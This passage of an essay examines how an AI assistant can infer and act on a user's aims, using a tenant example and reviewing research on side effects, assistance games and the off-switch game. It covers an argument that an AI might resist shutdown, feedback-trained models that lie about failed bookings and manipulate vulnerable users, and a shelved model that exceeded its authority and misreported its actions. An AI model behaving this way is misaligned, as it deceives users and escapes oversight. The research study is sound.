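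Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grids where an agent had to reach a target without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of them. *Relative reachability*, which penalises actions that put situations out of reach, failed in two. The full version of the new method passed all five, but a simpler version that learned by trial and error still disabled the off-switch. Just five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

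In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved their experiments to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die. They describe side effects as a version of the *frame problem*, because each action has many effects and nobody can list all the bad ones. Their agent used a single extra goal derived from random exploration.

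| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|
| Build grey patterns, few green cells nearby | 28% |
| Build grey patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells spread at random | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% |

In the third task, the agent also earned 11 per cent more reward than the ordinary one, so caution did not always lower its performance. But when the researchers increased λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

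These results are impressive, but they don't refute Armstrong. The scores counted only damage to green cells, because the designers of the tests had decided that green cells mattered. The agent never saw that score, so it learned to protect something people had chosen without being told what they had chosen. But nearly everything in SafeLife is a pattern that a player might care about, and the game has no irrelevant effects like air currents. Armstrong had warned that a model's assumptions can contain an unstated definition of what matters in this way.

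*Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot that can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. If the bucket holds ordinary water, the robot can undo the damage by refilling it. If somebody has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing the damage takes a lot of work. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, nothing can replace it. The robot can't solve this problem by avoiding every bucket, because almost any useful action is a disaster by some standard.

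Turner answered that his method is supposed to stop a machine from taking away people's power to correct it, and the molecules in the bucket don't matter for that purpose. The method was never supposed to work out what people would regard as a small change. Another participant, Vika, agreed with Armstrong that a penalty which ignores values can't distinguish a precious bucket from an ordinary one. She thought such penalties could still be worthwhile if they needed less information about preferences than full value learning, and Armstrong said he entirely agreed.

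A reporting rule inspired by Turner's work would select the effects that interfere with the most goals. It would work fairly well for the tenant, because money and time are useful for nearly anything she might want. It would include the 260 and the hour and leave out the meter. But it would also leave out the sister next door, who matters a great deal to this tenant but to hardly anyone else's plans.

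Researchers who measure side effects in working assistants must also specify which ones count. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified the permitted changes for each task. For example, a model moving a meeting was not allowed to send unrequested invitations to outside partners. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous and the models should have asked first, even though they had instructions to do so. The test measures whether changes exceeded the permitted limits, not whether they did harm. Its designers describe those limits as a default and accept that others could reasonably set different ones.

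The gap was much larger in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents. The agents completed over 95 per cent of harmless tasks but did so without causing unintended damage only 37 per cent of the time. The tasks were chosen to study such damage, so it is probably less common in everyday use.

### The open mall

An answer has side effects too, because it changes what people believe. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define epistemic side effects as changes to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that a system's stated objective doesn't mention. A system can give someone a false belief by moving their belongings while they're away, or leave people not knowing where something is by putting it where nobody can find it.

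It can also cause harm by telling the truth. In one of their examples, Bob wrongly thinks that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. His virtual assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and catches a disease, because there is a pandemic. Similarly, the tenant wrongly believes that her travel won't change, and a true statement about her rent leads her to act on that belief.

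Klassen and colleagues' remedy is to reward a robot partly for how well the next person will do, given what that person has been able to observe. At the end of its task, the robot receives its usual reward plus a multiple of the return it expects the human to get. They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks and leaves before a human comes in. She can't see what the robot did or what is inside closed cupboards. This is how much worse off she was under three ways of designing the robot:

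| Situation | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot allows for what she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the plates | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She wants the plates and checks only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and the robot's shortest route knocks over the warning sign | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| A cupboard left open would reveal food that has expired | −8 | −8 | 0 |

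The robot that assumed she could see everything put all the items in the cupboard that was quickest for her to reach, which would have been considerate if she had known they were there. The robot that allowed for what she didn't know took longer and returned each item to where she would look.

This shows that the idea works in principle, but Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible ways of behaving by hand, so the robot already knew what she might want. They list learning this from evidence as an open challenge. Their robot also has reason to avoid creating false beliefs only because of the losses that follow from them. With many people in the kitchen, somebody would have to decide whose losses count.

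In the expired food example, the robot protects the human by closing the cupboard, which keeps a true fact from her, because the simulation gives it no way to say that the food is old. An assistant that can talk could tell her the missing fact instead. If the tenant would otherwise stay put, refusing to tell her the rent avoids the average loss of 19, but telling her both the rent and the fares gains her 55.

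Assistants that advise millions of people could have such effects on a far larger scale. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) argues that the impact of these systems on people and other agents is what matters for ethics and safety, whether or not the systems can form justified beliefs.

### Scoring the answer

If a system chooses its answers by a score, somebody has to decide what the score rewards. Theories of communication have mostly judged a speaker either by what the listener believes or by what the listener does. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues propose a model of speakers who consider both. When a powerful system searches through very many possible answers, each standard can fail in its own way, and so can the user's approval.

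A system rewarded for giving people accurate beliefs can still harm them. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky includes an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that he will certainly die soon and that its report is 99.999 per cent reliable, having predicted that he will believe this and end his life. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost. The system didn't deceive him about what would happen, because its answer caused the death it predicted.

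The tenant could face a milder version. If the system says, "You'll decide against Riverside," and she trusts it enough not to view the flat, it has given her an accurate belief without helping her. Rewarding accuracy also doesn't solve the original problem. Unless the score weights her beliefs differently, the system would be rewarded as much for correcting those about the pollen count as those about the fares.

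Suppose the score rewards good outcomes instead. Yudkowsky pointed out that the system might then say something false if believing it would lead the person to the result the system counts as good. This happens with the Riverside numbers if the system may report only a rent figure. Telling the truth scores −19 on average, while falsely telling each tenant that her rent would rise by 200 keeps them all at home and scores 0.

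Allowing a longer answer removes this reason to lie. Reporting both the rent and the fares is worth 55, and no lie can do better on average if the tenant knows her aim and reasons well. The system has a reason to lie only when the answer is too short or when it expects her to decide badly. That expectation may be wrong, particularly if the system's idea of a good outcome leaves out her sister.

Approval is the easiest of the three to measure, and many people would approve of "your rent falls by 200". One could instead ask people after they have seen the results. Armstrong considered this in *Tools versus agents*, where a very capable planner summarises its plans for people to choose from. Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how the designers define "agree", the top plan could be to kill everyone and summarise this as curing everyone,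 since no one would be left to object. Another plan turns the planner into an agent that rewires people's minds until they approve of the summary. Nobody has built a planner this capable, but researchers have measured milder manipulation in models trained on users' feedback.

Defining a good summary without referring to how anyone reacts to it doesn't solve the problem either. If the definition omits something people value, such as their independence, the search will sacrifice it whenever that improves the score. Armstrong concluded that the criteria for a good summary play the same role in a tool as the utility function does in an agent. He acknowledged that people could check some summaries at random, but thought this was a weak safeguard.

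### A tool that ignores its reader

All of Armstrong's alarming plans depend on the planner taking account of how people will respond to its list, which he thought it would have to do. If a plan began by killing a series of named people, people would stop following it after the first death or two, so it wouldn't achieve anything and couldn't rank highly. The top plans would be ones that people never wanted to stop, or couldn't stop by the time they wanted to. One reader saw some hope in this, since a plan that people must willingly carry out may have to be more reasonable.

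Another commenter rejected the premise, arguing that a tool in Karnofsky's sense only reports which plans would score highest on P, the quantity its user asked it to maximise. It doesn't try to bring about a high value of P. If someone asks for a sturdy bridge, the tool ranks designs by how sturdy each bridge would be if built, not by whether showing the list will lead to a bridge. The calculation ignores the reader's reaction, so the tool has no incentive to make a design look seductive or to frighten anyone.

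This answers the cheapest-cure example well, since that example needs a system that predicts how the patient will take the news. But a further reply noted that the answer depends on what P contains. If P includes how people respond to seeing the plan, the incentive returns. If P leaves that out, the tool is safer in this respect, but its designers may find it harder to say what makes a plan good, because a plan's expected consequences are the natural measure of its quality.

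Choosing what to tell the tenant raises the same difficulty, because the value of reporting a fact depends on what she will do when she hears it. A system that could say anything to maximise this value would have the incentive the commenter wanted to avoid. Restricting it to true statements would stop it from lying about her rent, but it could still mention the fares and leave out the sister.

A safer method is to calculate for an ideal reader instead of the real one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures information by its value to someone who reasons perfectly. For each plausible aim, the system could work out which facts would change the best choice for such a reader, and report those. It would mention the fares if they rise by 260 and the hour if they rise by 150, without predicting the tenant's mood or looking for the wording that moves her most.

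However, an ideal reader never gets tired, so she would happily read about the beehives and forty other effects that each matter to one tenant in a thousand. To shorten the list, the system needs to know something about the real tenant's patience, which brings part of her reaction back into the calculation. A fixed limit of, say, three effects per answer would be crude, but the system would at least gain nothing from studying how she reacts.

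## Act on an uncertain reading without steering the person

A tenant who is tired of comparing figures might say, "Find me somewhere cheaper and sort out the lease." The system then has to act for her while it is still unsure what an hour's travel is worth to her, or whether she has a sister in Riverside. It could act on a wrong guess, or it could change what she wants until the guess is right, even if nobody designed it to.

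### Two players with one payoff

An *assistance game* is a formal model of a machine that helps a person whose reward function it does not know. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game between a human and a robot. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both know the initial probability of each possible reward function, but only the human knows which one is hers. Both receive the payoff her reward function gives, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

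This design corrects two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted her reward function would end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to serve her, and what it learns affects only how it does so. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that she behaves as if the robot weren't there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it.

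In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.80. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.20 on the robot's. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach the robot without being told to.

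The tenant has a similar reason to mention her sister, provided she realises that the system doesn't know about her sister. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that the human's best move generally depends on the robot's beliefs as well as on her own goal, because those beliefs influence what the robot does. It is hard for a tenant to account for the system's beliefs if she thinks she is talking to a database of rents. The model also assumes that the human knows her reward function completely, but a tenant who hasn't settled how much money her time is worth doesn't have a complete one.

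### Building a house the assistant can't see

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. The assistant has to plan without knowing the goal, which takes a lot of computation, and it needs an accurate model of how people behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The player has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. With 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types, counting air, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing it incorrectly loses 1.

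An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm was almost no help. Early in training, its attempts to place or break blocks tended to be wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next moves, and a search through possible sequences of moves uses those predictions to choose an action. The search method comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human.

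The assistant trained with simulated players, so its quality depended on how realistic they were. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a player. Two assumed that people build almost as efficiently as possible, and these finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants that trained with these two models did worst. The best assistants trained with models that combined imitation of recorded human play with some planning. A system that assumes the tenant chose her question with great care may go wrong for a similar reason.

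The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an experienced human helper. The middle columns show results with simulated players, and the last column shows results with 16 real players.

| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate a helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
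| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it misplaced several blocks and a player broke one or two, it removed the others.

These results are good evidence that a machine can be useful while it is still unsure of the goal. But every player had a fixed blueprint, and anyone could remove a wrong block in one move, whereas the tenant has no fixed plan and may need a year to get out of a lease.

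In one failed attempt with the standard algorithm, the researchers tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, instead of for both players' progress. They noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then have a reason to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### When it pays to wait

The best-known result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Let p(U) be the chance that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is at least as good as the other options when

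E[p(U) × U] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. If she always allows actions that help her and stops those that harm her, the left side keeps every gain and replaces every loss with 0, so the inequality always holds. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that both a gain and a loss are possible. The reasoning is the same as for the value of a clarifying question, because her decision tells the robot whether U is positive or negative.

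Suppose the tenant's program has found the flat in Riverside and can sign the lease. Given the probabilities inferred from her question about rent, signing at once is worth −19 a month on average, dropping the idea is worth 0, and asking her first is worth 55. Now suppose later remarks put the probability that she cares about rent alone at 80 per cent, with 15 per cent for total outgoings and 5 per cent for money and time. Signing at once is then worth 133, but asking first is still better, at 160.

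These figures hold only if she always gives the right answer. If she is wrong a tenth of the time, asking is worth about 141, which is still better than signing. If she is wrong a fifth of the time, asking is worth about 123, and the program would do better to sign without asking her. Asking and signing are worth the same when she is wrong about one time in seven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

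A robot that is unsure what a person wants has more reason to wait for her decision, though doubts about her judgement weaken that reason. If it is certain what she wants, it should wait only if she never makes mistakes. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then couldn't find anything useful to propose. In the paper's simulations, the loss from excessive uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

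Waiting alone does little for the forgetful tenant. If the program asks, "Shall I sign for the Riverside flat?", she says yes because she hasn't thought of the fares. The human in the model decides based on the action's actual value to her. The program can bring the tenant closer to deciding that way by mentioning the 260 when it asks.

A more serious limitation of the model, which the paper acknowledges, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

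### A machine that has finished learning

Yudkowsky objects that a capable machine would do exactly this, a problem known as *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

In the blog's example, an AI thinks that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, somebody shouts and lunges for the off switch, which makes blue paperclips look unlikely. Russell's side argues that the AI should let itself be switched off, because people will pursue what they want more reliably than a machine that has to guess between the two remaining theories. Yudkowsky's side argues that, by its own calculation, the AI does better to resist being switched off, gather evidence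 until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that one. If people wanted none of the three, the AI would still make red paperclips or yellow staples.

Russell replied that the AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth zero probability at the start. With a broader prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the utility function it settled on was only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. He also questioned the plan to resist and keep observing. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might do harm, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so the argument for waiting applies again.

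Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects no further evidence worth the effort of finding, and it can predict that moment and protect itself in advance. He accepted that a rule for learning human values could be much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that a machine would still refuse correction if the rule were imperfect, and would never need it if the rule were perfect. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

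Suppose the tenant values the hour at 100 a month and living next door to her sister at 200, so that moving would leave her 40 better off overall. Her program counts only rent, fares and travel time. After months of observation it has learned the value of the hour exactly, and it calculates that moving would leave her 160 worse off. When she tells it to take the Riverside flat, it can explain her choice only as a mistake. Its designers could add a term for relatives, but the next tenant may care about something else they left out, such as a quiet street.

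Russell is right that a broad prior makes this less likely, and the machine has a real incentive to wait as long as it expects to learn from the person's decision. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, so a machine may stay unsure after it has learned all it can. If, as far as the machine can tell, the person's refusal no longer depends on U, the refusal gives it no information about U, and the inequality gives it no reason to prefer waiting. Designers who want a program that always stops when told to will need to give it a separate reason to stop.

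### Preferences made on the spot

Assistance games usually assume that the person's preferences stay the same while the machine learns them. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave an early reason to doubt this. They offered people pairs of gambles with similar average winnings, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the gamble they were more likely to win, but then asked for more money to sell the other. The usual explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. On this view, people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one, and how they are asked influences the preference they construct.

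The tenant might do the same with flats. She might choose the small one near work, but name a higher figure for the large one in Riverside when the system asks for the highest rent she would pay for each. A system that used either method alone would record a clear preference. If it used both, it could show her that her answers conflict and let her think about why. She may still construct her preference at that point, but she would know about the conflict.

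Acting on a preference can also change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By his present standards, the assistant should encourage him and keep doing so. But if he became a poet, he would dislike the life and judge that the assistant had made him miserable.

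Suppose the tenant values living next door to her sister at 200, minds the hour's travel at 300, and the other effects of moving total −60. Moving scores −160 today, but after six months on the bus she might no longer mind the travel, and moving would then score +140. More evidence about what she wants today can't settle which score the system should use. The system can tell her that some people get used to a longer journey and others don't, and let her decide how much weight to give the preferences she may have later.

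### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the reward function can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would rate being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system's total depends on whether it uses Bob's original ratings or his later ones.

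| Times the system shows him conspiracy theories | Bob scores each time as he then is | Bob as he was at the start scores everything | Bob as he ends up scores everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time work roughly like this. A system that scores everything by his final opinion is worse, because converting him raises the score after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this second system to ordinary training on human ratings, in which people judge a chatbot's answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

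A system that follows Bob's original opinion, which looks like a safer standard, would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he was one when he started using it, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. Planning only one step ahead would protect the original Bob, but in another of their examples, a system that plans this way chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

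They compare eight such standards and find faults in all of them. The most cautious standard accepts a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to leave him alone. This standard would also rule out much useful help.

The numbers also don't determine whether the influence is bad. If the system offered piano lessons to a boy who hated the first one and loved the rest, the table would be the same, but many parents would approve. Carroll and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

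It seems reasonable to judge the influence of an assistant that advises on flats by whether the tenant would still accept it if she knew about it. If the assistant tells her that she could read on the bus, she can weigh that for herself. But she would probably object if she found out that it was sending her cheerful commuting stories every morning because tenants who stop minding the journey give it higher ratings.

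### What a thumbs-up can teach

Developers may want to train chatbots on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and reflect individual tastes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the model behaved harmfully in all four settings the researchers tested.

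In one setting, the model had to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A program helping the tenant find a flat would be doing the same if it failed to arrange a viewing and then criticised the neighbourhood.

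In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a more realistic mix of users, in which most rewarded sound advice and a few rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to give them that encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from background details that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. A helpful assistant also has to infer what a person is like from a few details, but here, getting better at this let the model target harm more precisely.

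The researchers tried to prevent this by adding safety examples to the training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Those scores could falsely reassure a developer. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning in private, it mostly justified whatever training had rewarded.

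The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of the settings unrealistic, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with real people. They do show that a few users who reward bad behaviour are enough to cause it. A milder version occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

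A developer who trained the tenant's assistant on her ratings would have to decide when to collect them. The tenant might give "your rent falls by 200" a thumbs-up on the day and a thumbs-down after paying her first month's fares. Waiting for the second rating would catch that mistake but also give the assistant a month to improve its score by changing her mind.

### Knowing an aim and having permission

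OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during OpenAI's own testing, the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions in some tests and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

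Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that Astra sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe. In a separate incident on 20 September, a different model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. These accounts of the tests rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report and give no figures for how often Astra overstepped.

They also don't suggest that the model had misunderstood what its users were trying to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. An agent that pushes too hard may have understood its user's aim correctly, but that doesn't give it the authority to do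 whatever the aim requires.

A program that only weighs expected gains and losses can easily miss this distinction. Suppose it assigns a 97 per cent probability to the tenant caring only about rent and 3 per cent to her caring about total outgoings. Asking before it signs the lease is then worth only 0.03 × 60 = 1.80 a month. If it counts interrupting her as a greater loss than that, it signs. Most tenants would be furious if a program signed a lease for them without asking, including many who wanted the flat.

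Permission protects her better as a limit on what the program may do, whatever it calculates, than as one more preference for it to weigh. If the program counted her wish to be consulted as a preference, it would ask more often, but a large enough saving would outweigh that wish. Its estimate of the saving may also be wrong in just the cases where she would have refused. She could let it search listings, ask agents for figures and book viewings, but not sign, pay a deposit or give notice on her present flat. The program would use what it infers about her to choose which viewings to book, never to expand what it is allowed to do.

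Because of these limits, somebody else may take the flat overnight while the program waits for her reply. She can reduce that risk by authorizing it in advance to sign, for instance, for any flat within walking distance of her office that leaves her at least 100 a month better off. The program must still interpret her words, since "sort out the lease" could mean preparing the papers or signing them. For a step that is hard to undo, it should take the narrower meaning until she confirms the wider one.

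She also needs the program to tell her honestly what it has done. If it wrongly gives notice on her flat and tells her that evening, she can ring her landlord and may be able to withdraw the notice. If it reports only that everything is going well, she might not find out until the landlord starts showing other people round.

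## Test whether the reading was right

Suppose the assistant mentions the fares and the tenant stays where she is. Nobody has ever observed a utility function, so every test of whether the assistant read her correctly has to compare its reading with something easier to observe. The same reading can pass or fail depending on what the test compares it with.

The forgetful tenant wants to spend less overall but overlooks bus fares. A system assumes she cares only about rent and tells her that her rent will fall by 200, and she moves.

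| Stand-in for what she wants | How the reading "rent alone" does |
|---|---|
| The aim a researcher gave to a simulated tenant | Fails if the researcher chose total outgoings, passes if the researcher chose rent |
| Her rating straight after the answer | Passes |
| Her satisfaction after a month in Riverside | Fails, if she connects the bus fares with the answer |
| Her judgement once somebody shows her the fares | Fails |
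| Her next choice between two flats | Passes, if she overlooks the fares again |

### Tenants invented by a researcher

A researcher who writes an aim into a simulated user's prompt knows exactly what the system should find and can repeat the test thousands of times. Many tests of clarifying questions and memory work this way. They can show that a system missed an aim it could have found, but not that real people have such aims or reveal them the way a simulated user does.

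*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns. A language model usually plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable.

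The simulators made the agent's job easier partly by giving it too much information at the start. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only her first name, while a simulated one supplies her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. Their manner also differed from people's:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
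| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated tenant of this kind would probably open with "I'm comparing my total monthly costs, including bus fares", so the system would have nothing to infer.

A better language model doesn't reliably make a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the agent's success with it matched the results with people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models trained to imitate users or characters did no better. In a small trial, the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its behaviour became more human in some ways and less human in others.

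Developers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that simulated users changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two assistants means little if their developers used different simulators.

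Using real people doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study played customers with goals they had read on a screen, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. They behaved more like real customers than the simulators did, but the goals still weren't their own. Someone who has just read that she cares about total spending is also unlikely to forget the bus fares.

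The study also compared participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded with τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the final database matches the expected result. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33 per cent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. That is probably right, but τ-bench has known errors, and some participants may have missed a mistake in their booking. Replacing the participants' ratings with a language model's wouldn't settle the question, since GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for seeming human and slightly lower ones for completing the task.

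Tests without real users can also mislead in medicine. According to the University of Oxford, language models now excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge, but in a large study, members of the public who used them for medical decisions did no better than with traditional methods.

### Ratings on the day and ratings afterwards

A rating given straight after an answer can show whether the person found it clear and relevant to her aims, but it can't reflect anything she has yet to find out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes in a simulated shop.

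Each of the 200 participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask a chatbot about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was the measure of regret.

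Because the researchers had set the requirement, they could also score each participant. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid 500 when the cheapest suitable product cost 400 scored 0.8.

Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied both sets of ratings.

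| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Later rating (1–5) | Score for the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, but people who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how good their decisions were. In one example from the paper, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while a model trained the other way correctly said that none did.

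The later rating was much better, but people who bought nothing received no new information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a bargain they had missed. Similarly, a tenant who stays put because of bad advice may never learn that she would have been happier in Riverside.

Waiting longer brings other difficulties. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with about 60 per cent of the control group.

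Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The early measure was too negative here and too positive in the shop, so a developer can't assume that immediate reactions always err in the same direction.

People who followed the advice also reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who didn't. But people in the control group who followed GPT-4o's suggestions about hobbies improved at least as much, so the improvement isn't good evidence that GPT-4o had understood people's problems. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Well-being is also a coarse measure for most requests, since losing 60 a month on bus fares would hardly affect a tenant's score on a depression questionnaire.

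Repeated use can change the result again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI systems that sought a relationship with the user put people in a better mood than systems that avoided one, by 2.53 percentage points. But this benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and people's psychological health didn't improve.

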